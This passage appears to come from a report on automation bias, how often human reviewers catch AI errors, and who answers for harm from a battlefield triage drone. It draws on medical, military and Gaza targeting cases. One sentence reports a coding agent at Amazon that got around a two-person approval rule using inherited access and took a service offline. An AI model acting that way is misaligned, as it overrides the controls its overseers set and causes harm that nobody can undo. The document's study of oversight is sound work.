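Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of one kind of work or also took on a later step. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the example of an alarm that reports a problem and also advises operators how to respond.

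They summarised the results as a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29). These losses seemed most likely when a machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. The drone would make that change if its screen showed "treat this man first" instead of "severe".

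A breakdown is easier to notice than bad advice. A drone that grades a severed artery as mild gives the medic no signal that anything is wrong. The pooled result is therefore better evidence of how a medic would cope if the drone crashed than of how many wrong grades he would catch.

It may not apply to professionals either. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any measure, including performance after a breakdown. Another found that airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked. The other two used military personnel. One found no effect, and the other found that participants did worse at routine drone routing with more automation, although they were not specialists in that task. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study, licensed nuclear plant operators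 had better awareness with more automation.

These results don't refute the trade-off, because the experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. But they make −0.34 unsuitable for a risk estimate for trained medics.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested over-reliance directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to probable cancer. They showed the radiologists a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

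The first two percentage columns below give the published results. The last two are calculated with the formula for the risk per case, counting disagreement with a correct suggestion as a wrongful override.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong (catch rate) | Right overall if the tool errs in 30% of cases | Tool's error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
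| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 43% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 28% |

A tool that errs in 30% of cases is right in 70% by itself. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only slightly. The other two groups missed most of the tool's errors and overturned about a fifth of its correct answers.

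The table makes human review look worse than it would be in a clinic. Neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can lead to the same care, so some of the wrong answers would have harmed nobody. The radiologists had also just learned to trust the system after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row. Still, most of them missed the error even though they all had the evidence they needed in the mammogram on the screen and could have ignored the suggestion.

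Explaining an AI model's advice did little to help clinicians catch its errors in an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's advice came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. ATRACT's heat maps are the same kind of explanation, so the project team can't assume that they will help medics catch wrong labels.

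Automation bias may not be specific to automation. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 doctors advice on chest X-rays, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever source they were told it came from. A hospital may therefore not reduce the problem by replacing a tool's suggestions with those of a colleague looking at the same screen.

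Advice from language models has a similar effect, even on doctors trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases in 75 minutes with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

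That gap understates the effect, because it includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors scored only about 62% on the other three. Doctors earned credit for diagnostic reasoning as well as the final answer, so the scores can't be converted into the share of errors they caught. The trial was also small, and doctors can learn more from a real patient than from a written case.

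Doctors can be too sceptical as well. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so most of the overrides may have been right, but a clinician who habitually dismisses alerts will sometimes dismiss one that matters. The same doctor can have a low catch rate with one tool and a high wrongful override rate with another.

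### Swedish breast screening

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, followed about 106,000 women, whereas the experiments described so far tested doctors on prepared cases. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and any suspicious areas the software had marked.

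When each function is rated separately, the software has no action autonomy over the diagnosis, which a radiologist always made. But it has high autonomy over the number of readers, because it sent scans to one person instead of two without anyone's approval.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. About the same share of women in each group were recalled and turned out not to have cancer (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without). These figures don't show what happened to cancers that the software scored low and the single reader then missed.

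The final results answer much of that question. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the group screened without AI (1.76 per 1,000). Given the uncertainty, the true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group.

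Interval cancers are a good test because they reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. A triage drone needs a similar measure, such as a later count of all casualties, including those the drone didn't find.

The MASAI trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, because it compared two whole screening arrangements and did not plant errors. Its good result could be due to accurate software, alert radiologists or both. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. In the 2023 experiment, the less experienced readers caught less than half as many errors as the most experienced ones, so a clinic with junior staff may not get the same result as MASAI.

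### Experiments with military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) report the largest experiment on over-reliance in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants made an initial judgement and could change it after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

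People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introductory course might therefore move soldiers from distrust to over-reliance, but the study didn't test the effect of a course. It compared people who already differed in knowledge, and they were members of the public with nothing at stake.

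Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions to kill by having more than 500 people judge whether images showed enemy fighters or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers showed the images only briefly to make the task uncertain, so the exact rates won't carry over to a military headquarters. But the experiment does show that people can approve an attack because of random advice.

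There is much less evidence from serving personnel. The two older experiments with military participants in the pooled analysis measured how well participants worked with functioning automation, not whether they caught its errors. Dstl's triage trials measured willingness to delegate, which may predict over-reliance, but a medic who would delegate to a good adviser might still catch its mistakes.

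### Reports from Gaza

The most detailed public claims about how people approve targets in wartime concern the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it for the Israeli magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

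The officers also said that army staff had tested the system by manually checking a sample of several hundred names, and had concluded that Lavender was right about a person's links to Hamas in about 90% of cases. If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. The reports don't say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

If the description of the review is accurate, the officers caught almost none of the most serious errors, in which the software mistook a male civilian for a militant. Checking that a target is male can reveal that a militant's wife now has his phone, but not that a man is a civilian. The sample measured the tool's accuracy, not how many of the remaining errors the officers would find.

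The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it complies with international law and the military's own rules.

This dispute is partly about words, because a database that combines several sources and ranks the results could fit both descriptions. The more important disagreement is over what the analysts did, and outsiders can't settle it without the review records. The figures of 20 seconds, 90% and 37,000 all come from anonymous officers. Both accounts could be true, because the military described what its rules require (the stated level of autonomy), while the officers described the level in use.

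Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military confirmed in 2023 that it uses the system and said the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match could mean that the machine is accurate, but it would also occur if people approved every recommendation.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported a case in which a person did catch an error. An Israeli intelligence officer found that a system had attached a spreadsheet labelled "finals" to several people's files. It was a list of about 1,000 students taking exams, and in some of the files it was the only incriminating evidence. The officer could read the document and recognise what it was, which someone who saw only a name and a score could not have done.

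### Counting incidents by level of autonomy

Records of real failures may not be a better guide than experiments. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of them, they checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk to investors. In half of those cases, the companies had never disclosed it.

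The paper's coding scheme also assigns each incident one of four levels of action autonomy, based on the OECD's. An organisation counts as having a human in the loop only if a person reviewed each case, and the person harmed never counts as that human. However, the paper gives no results by level, so it doesn't show whether more autonomous systems cause more harm. The 1,901 incidents include only those in which a company registered with the American securities regulator provided or deployed the system, which leaves out software that an army or a public hospital built for itself.

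Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared 695 incidents involving AI agents by level of autonomy. They classed autonomy as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made and high if the agent led the task. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 at both levels, but the failures took different forms. The high-autonomy incidents included harm to people who had never used the agent, actions that nobody could undo, and lapses in supervisors' attention while the system still seemed to work.

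This is a reason to consider all 12 failures when assessing a low-autonomy tool, but it doesn't show how often each occurs. Calculating a rate requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents with advisory tools and ten with autonomous ones. If people used the advisory tools a million times and the autonomous ones 20,000 times, the rates are 4 and 50 per 100,000 uses. The risk per use is then more than twelve times as high for the autonomous tools, despite their lower incident count. Neither paper gives figures for use.

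The databases also miss many events. Allmendinger and colleagues note that they depend on media coverage and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies' own filings reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which implies that the search missed about 230 in total. The databases are probably more likely to miss a doctor accepting a tool's wrong advice, which may be recorded only as the doctor's mistake, than a driverless car hitting someone, which makes the news as an AI failure.

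Incident data often omit the tool's level of autonomy. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the AI Incident Database covers autonomy only in an optional scheme. Catch rates are also hard to estimate from incident data, because an error that someone catches in time usually does no harm and so is never counted as an incident. Even a complete database of harm would include hardly any of the errors that reviewers caught.

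### Whether approval is a real safeguard

The case for human approval rests on people who rejected a machine's output. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected none. Like the officer who recognised the exam list, he had evidence from outside the system. Nobody would have used that evidence if either system had acted by itself.

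Famous cases can't provide a catch rate, but the experiments suggest that people catch fewer errors than the word "approval" implies. A system's design can also make approval meaningless. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's defence system that has to hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop but has five thousandths of a second for each target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which was still too little given the information they had.

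Software can sometimes also bypass the approval step. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon that inherited an engineer's access rights, got around a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A designer who relies on approval must make the action technically impossible without it.

An approval step therefore protects people only from the errors that reviewers catch. If nobody has measured the share they catch, it would be prudent to assume a low one, such as the inexperienced radiologists' 20%, and check whether the tool is still acceptable. At that rate, a tool that errs in 10% of cases would leave 80 uncorrected errors in every 1,000 cases.

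### Advice that nobody can check

Simpson argues that a commander will gain most from AI exactly when she can't check its advice. His example is the 37th move played by the program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and by the program's estimate there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, but it turned out to be decisive.

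Simpson expects military decision support to produce similar surprises. Advice adds little if a commander would have done the same thing without it, whereas advice that contradicts accepted tactics might catch the enemy unprepared. But a commander who accepts only what makes sense to her will reject such advice. She can't judge it on its merits because it looks bad by the standards of accepted tactics, so Simpson thinks she can go only by how reliable the system has been in general.

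The formula for the risk per case supports part of this. Suppose the commander can't tell good surprising advice from bad and rejects a share r of it. Her catch rate and her wrongful override rate are then both r. If e is the tool's error rate on surprising advice, and her own plan is right whenever the tool is wrong, the chance of a wrong decision is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = e + r(1 − 2e)

She should accept every recommendation when e is below 50%, because each rejection makes things worse on average, and reject every recommendation when e is above 50%. Studying a recommendation doesn't help her in either case.

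The important number, however, is the error rate on surprising advice, which can be high even when a tool's overall record is good. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are what any commander would have chosen, and all 900 are right. The other 100 are surprising, and half of them are wrong. The tool's overall accuracy is still 95%.

It takes a long time to build a record of only a tool's surprising recommendations. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of them are errors, a military would need a record of about 30, all correct. If one recommendation in ten is surprising, that means about 300 recommendations with known outcomes. AlphaGo could play itself thousands of times under fixed rules, but Simpson himself points out that war differs from training because a real enemy adapts. Part of the record may therefore be out of date by the time it is large enough. A commander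 also rarely learns what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

The 50% threshold applies only if accepting bad advice is as harmful as rejecting good advice. The harms may be similar when software proposes where to send supplies. But when it proposes a person to kill, accepting a wrong name kills a civilian, while rejecting a right one spares a fighter whom the army may find again. Nobody can verify in advance that a surprising plan is brilliant, but whether a surprising target is a fighter is a fact about the present, for which there should be evidence. If the tool can't supply any, its proposal is a reason to investigate the man but not to attack him.

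Even surprising plans often depend on facts that people can check. In another of Simpson's examples, a system recommends sending a tank into a town, where enemy infantry could normally destroy it. The recommendation might be based on the system's conclusion that there is no infantry nearby. If the system displayed that conclusion, the commander could send a small drone to check it. She still couldn't judge the whole plan, but she could find out whether that conclusion was wrong.

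Simpson compares this with medicine. A patient may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain and accept a worse chance of recovery, because the risk is the patient's own. Soldiers can't refuse in the same way, and Simpson concludes that commanders have a duty to follow a system's recommendation if their military knows that doing so will achieve the objective better and at less risk. But without a long record of surprising recommendations in similar conditions, a military doesn't know this, and the duty doesn't arise.

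### What raises the catch rate

The best-supported way to help people catch a tool's errors is to give them **independent information**. Both Petrov and the officer who found the exam list relied on it, and in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. But the case of the radiologists shows that having the information isn't enough if people see the tool's answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people liked them less. The evidence is fairly good for online tasks but mostly anecdotal for medicine and war.

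**Expertise** in the task seems to help. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, though there were only five of them and they still missed more than half. General training in AI looks less effective, since Qazi's doctors had 20 hours of it and still missed errors. Expertise can also fade once people rely on a tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI in some procedures. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

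There is only weak experimental evidence that giving people more time helps them catch a tool's errors. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Extra time probably helps only if people use it to look at something new. A medic gains nothing by spending another minute rereading the tool's grade, but could use that minute to check the casualty for bleeding.

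Older experiments with students provide some support for giving people feedback. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), participants who experienced the automation's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but some participants still followed a wrong one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy. No study of this kind has followed medics or targeting officers through months of real work. Feedback is also much harder to provide there, since a medic who hands a casualty over to an evacuation crew may never hear whether the drone's grade was right.

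## Who answers for the harm at each level

If a tool's error gets past the person checking it and somebody dies, the family and the public will want someone to answer for the death. If nobody can fairly or effectively do so, there is an accountability gap. The level of autonomy matters because it changes what each person involved could have known and controlled.

### The argument for a gap

The philosophical debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, who had control depends on the operating manual, because the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if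 the candle explodes, the maker is.

A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Its behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered since then, so the maker can't describe it in advance and the operator can't predict it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

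One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. In a footnote, he considers having an expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects the idea because a place with enough experts to check the machine wouldn't need it. ATRACT is a halfway case because there is a medic, but the drone is meant for the minutes when he can't get to every casualty to check.

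The argument is weaker for most current medical AI, because makers usually train a network and then freeze it before sale. They can measure how often the version they sell is wrong, even though they can't predict which patients it will get wrong. A drug company can't predict which patients will react badly either, but it still has to answer for its testing and warnings.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the problem to war, using the case of an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers can reply that they built the weapon to choose for itself. The officer who ordered its use didn't control the choice, so punishing the officer would be unfair. Punishing the machine is impossible. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war.

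Sparrow's argument concerns weapons that act alone. If software only recommends a target and an officer approves it, the officer has made a decision and can answer for it. But she may have known so little about the target that blaming her is hardly fairer than blaming the officer in Sparrow's example.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has conflated several problems. The examples in the last column apply the paper's distinctions to the drone.

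| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and a soldier still bled to death |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to other people | The medic can't tell the family why the software graded the man's injury as mild |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain it to the public | The ministry has no explanation because a contractor keeps the details secret |
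| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | An engineer assumes that missed casualties are the medic's problem |

Learning machines are one cause of these gaps. Another is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them has enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Large bureaucracies had this problem long before AI, and it could also arise when people use a drone that follows simple fixed rules.

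Closing one gap can leave the others open. Compulsory insurance would compensate a dead soldier's family without telling them what happened. A screen that explained the software's grades might help the medic answer the family's questions, but it wouldn't make the engineer feel responsible for missed casualties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to consider people and machines together, and to keep the whole system responsive to human reasons and within human abilities.

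### Tracing responsibility to earlier decisions

The best reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can answer for accepting a risk even if they didn't foresee the particular accident. Suppose tests show that a drone misses 5% of casualties, and a general approves it for a campaign with 1,000 casualties. The general doesn't know which casualties the drone will miss, but he has accepted that it will miss about 50 and can explain why, for instance because medics without the drone would miss more.

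Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people who set aims, impose limits and carry out orders, and that it could do the same for the people who build autonomous weapons and send them into action. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone in a prestigious office could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This would ensure that someone is answerable, but an official who had no power to withdraw the machine would be a scapegoat, even after agreeing to the role.

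A more radical reply is that sometimes nobody is to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and that society tolerates this if engineers have kept the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing over what it means for AI.

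The reply therefore holds only if somebody has measured the error rate and somebody with the power to refuse has accepted it. Nobody has yet measured how often ATRACT would miss a wounded soldier in the field. A commander who used it now would be accepting an unknown risk, and would have to answer for that decision.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the wrong person answers for the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system that he or she barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

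The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed a road with her bicycle. American accident investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The investigators criticised the company's safety management, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since the investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually needed no help.

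Makers and commanders can shift blame more easily with advisory tools than with fully autonomous ones, because a person always formally makes the decision. If a drone dispatches vehicles by itself and leaves a man to die, investigators have to look at its makers and the commander who deployed it, but if a medic accepted the drone's list, both can blame the medic. Tools that act unless someone vetoes them may be the worst, because the operator has the formal power to stop them but often no time to do so.

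The two problems also make each other worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, note that people who can't find anyone who deserves blame may look for a scapegoat. The World Health Organization has warned that doctors could become scapegoats for technical decisions beyond their control, according to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026).

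### One missed casualty at four levels

Suppose four soldiers are wounded, and one is bleeding in a ditch with his chest strap loose. The drone films him, but the software doesn't recognise him as a person. The medic treats the other three, and the man in the ditch dies.

The table shows what three of the people involved could have known and controlled. In the first row, the screen shows the whole video with boxes around the people the software has found, and in the second it shows only a ranked list. In the third, the software sends a vehicle to the first person on the list unless the medic objects within 20 seconds. In the last, it sends the vehicle without giving the medic a chance to object.

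| What the drone does | Medic | Commander | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays findings | Could have spotted the man, given time to watch the video | Could have had someone else watch the video too | Could have measured how often the software misses people in cover |
| Recommends an order | Could know that lists are sometimes incomplete, but not who was missing | Could have ordered a search beyond the list | Could also have marked the areas that the drone had not searched properly |
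| Acts unless vetoed | Could stop a vehicle, but not send one to a man nobody had seen | Chose where to allow this mode | Also set the length of the veto window |
| Acts alone | Could do nothing until afterwards | Chose this mode and how many vehicles to hold back | Also wrote the rules for dispatch |

The state's position is the same at every level. Its defence ministry chose the supplier, set the acceptable miss rate, approved the training and decided how many medics to send. Although no official was near the ditch, the state had more control over the risk than anyone on the battlefield.

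The first two rows have the same OECD level, so assigning responsibility by the stated level of autonomy would mean holding a medic who had only a list as responsible as one who had the full video.

### What the law says about medical tools

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. In England, a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the same conduct, provided that opinion stands up to logical analysis. As more doctors rely on a tool, relying on it becomes easier to defend, and ignoring it may become harder to defend. Hospitals usually pay the damages for doctors they employ, but the doctor may still face a professional regulator.

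Causation is a serious obstacle to negligence claims over help that came too late. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. By the same reasoning, if the man in the ditch had a 40% chance of surviving with prompt treatment, his family would lose a negligence claim even if everyone involved had been careless. If a drone missed ten such men, on average four would die who would have survived with prompt treatment, and none of the ten families would win. Better explanations from the software would not close this gap, because it comes from the legal rule on causation and not from machine learning.

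Makers face a different kind of claim, product liability, in which the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it fails to do so. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

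The directive also helps patients whose doctors passed on a tool's wrong advice. A maker can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital. That removes one incentive to shift blame onto the doctor. But the patient still has to show that the product was defective. If a maker truthfully states that its software misses 5% of tumours, one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect.

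Zhang proposes rules that depend on the tool's level of autonomy. Doctors would bear full responsibility for simple tools such as transcription software. With advisory software, they would answer for their clinical decisions, while developers would answer for defects that a careful doctor couldn't have detected. With "collaborative" AI, responsibility would begin to move to patients who had received a full explanation. With autonomous AI, the patient would bear the main responsibility, unless the system went beyond what the patient had authorised, in which case the developer would bear it.

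The rule for advisory software is sensible because it bases responsibility on what the doctor could know. The rules for the two higher levels are much less convincing. An unconscious soldier can't authorise anything, and patients who can agree to a risk still can't inspect or improve the software, so making them bear the loss weakens the developer's incentive to prevent it.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how people might judge doctors who use AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual dose, the doctor gained no similar benefit from rejecting its advice.

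Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 73% when an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. If people judged the medic in the same way, it would hardly help him that the drone had also missed the man in the ditch.

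These reactions give clinicians a reason to accept a tool's advice. Doing so would lower the wrongful override rate, but probably the catch rate as well. In the same study, telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced support for the patient from 73% to 49% where the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, and from 50% to 34% where both had missed the bleed, which suggests a partial remedy. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with one another.

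If software acts without a clinician, there is no doctor's judgement to blame. The company that makes LumineticsCore, an autonomous eye-screening system, has accepted this and carries malpractice insurance for the software's diagnoses.

### What the law says about war

British courts would probably not hold the medic personally liable. In 1996, the Court of Appeal ruled that soldiers owe one another no duty of care in negligence while they are fighting the enemy. The defence ministry has less protection for decisions it made beforehand. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims about equipment and training. One soldier died when another British tank fired on his tank, and his family argued that the ministry should have provided better technology and training for identifying friendly vehicles. The court didn't decide whether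 the ministry had been negligent, but a family could make a similar argument about a triage drone the ministry bought without adequate tests.

American law offers soldiers much less. It generally bars them from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. It also protects contractors from claims about a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Soldiers and their families can receive compensation in both countries without proving fault, but receiving a payment doesn't establish who made the mistake.

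International law puts a duty on the state. The first Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for and collect the wounded. An army wouldn't necessarily breach that duty by missing one man, but it might if it stopped looking beyond the drone's list, especially as enemy soldiers and civilians would not be wearing the chest straps. In the project's checklist, Lee and colleagues insist that a badly wounded civilian should come before a less seriously wounded ally. Medics would be responsible for applying that rule even though the software would have less information about the civilian.

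Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes only if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, and it isn't a war crime to honestly fail to find a casualty or to decide to trust a drone. The commander in the triage case would therefore answer, if at all, through military discipline or an inquiry.

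The doctrine is also little help when software recommends attacking a civilian. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an officer who honestly believed the target was a fighter would normally have a defence. A persuasive but wrong recommendation makes that defence stronger. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient, a standard that might cover a commander who knew a system was often wrong and still ordered officers to approve its targets in seconds.

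After real mistakes, discipline is more common than prosecution. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. Military investigators blamed human errors made worse by procedural and equipment failures. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because the investigators concluded that nobody had intended to attack a hospital.

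The state is easier to hold responsible in principle. It answers for violations by its armed forces whether or not they used software and whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual. In practice, foreign courts usually can't hear claims against a state for what its armed forces did, so victims often depend on that state's willingness to investigate and pay compensation. Blanchard and Bruun warn that opaque software and the large number of people involved could make such investigations harder, especially if the error was made while compiling the target list.

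British law and the pattern that Elish describes suggest the following for the missed casualty. The last column is a prediction, since no triage drone has yet led to such a case.

| What the drone does | Who could answer in law | Who is likely to take the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Displays findings | The ministry for equipment and training; the maker for a defect | The medic, for missing a man who was on the screen |
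| Recommends an order | The same | The medic, for accepting the list |
| Acts unless vetoed | The same, with more attention to the veto window | The medic, unless records show that he had no time to object |
| Acts alone | The same, with more attention to the decision to allow this mode | The commander or the maker, or nobody |

### ATRACT's answer

Under the disclaimer in ATRACT's checklist, "ultimate legal and ethical judgements are the responsibility of the human operator." Lee and colleagues also want the project to map responsibility from design to deployment, including the developers of each component, the people who tested the drone, those in authority over them and the users. These two ideas conflict, because a map that spreads responsibility is of little use if the operator always carries the final share.

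A British case study on AI advice for commanders, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, has the same weakness. In its hypothetical case, a commander launches a strike on a system's recommendation and kills civilians because the data were flawed. The study holds the developer responsible for the system's accuracy and the military organisation responsible for training and guidelines, while the commander remains "ultimately accountable". This doesn't settle who answers for the deaths if the developer knew that the data were unreliable and the commander didn't.

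The checklist also doesn't cover actual use. Lee and colleagues ask who will be responsible for errors and for overseeing fixes, but only "from development to testing". That is understandable for a research project, but an army adopting the checklist would first have to extend it to cover use.

Whether a medic under fire can carry the final share of responsibility depends on what he could know and control. He can reasonably answer for walking past a man who was visibly bleeding or ignoring a warning he had time to read, but not for a chest-strap mix-up that looked normal on the screen or a casualty who never appeared on it. Lee and colleagues expect users to be able to explain how and why they made decisions based on the drone's recommendations, but a medic who made four such decisions in ten minutes may not remember enough to do so.

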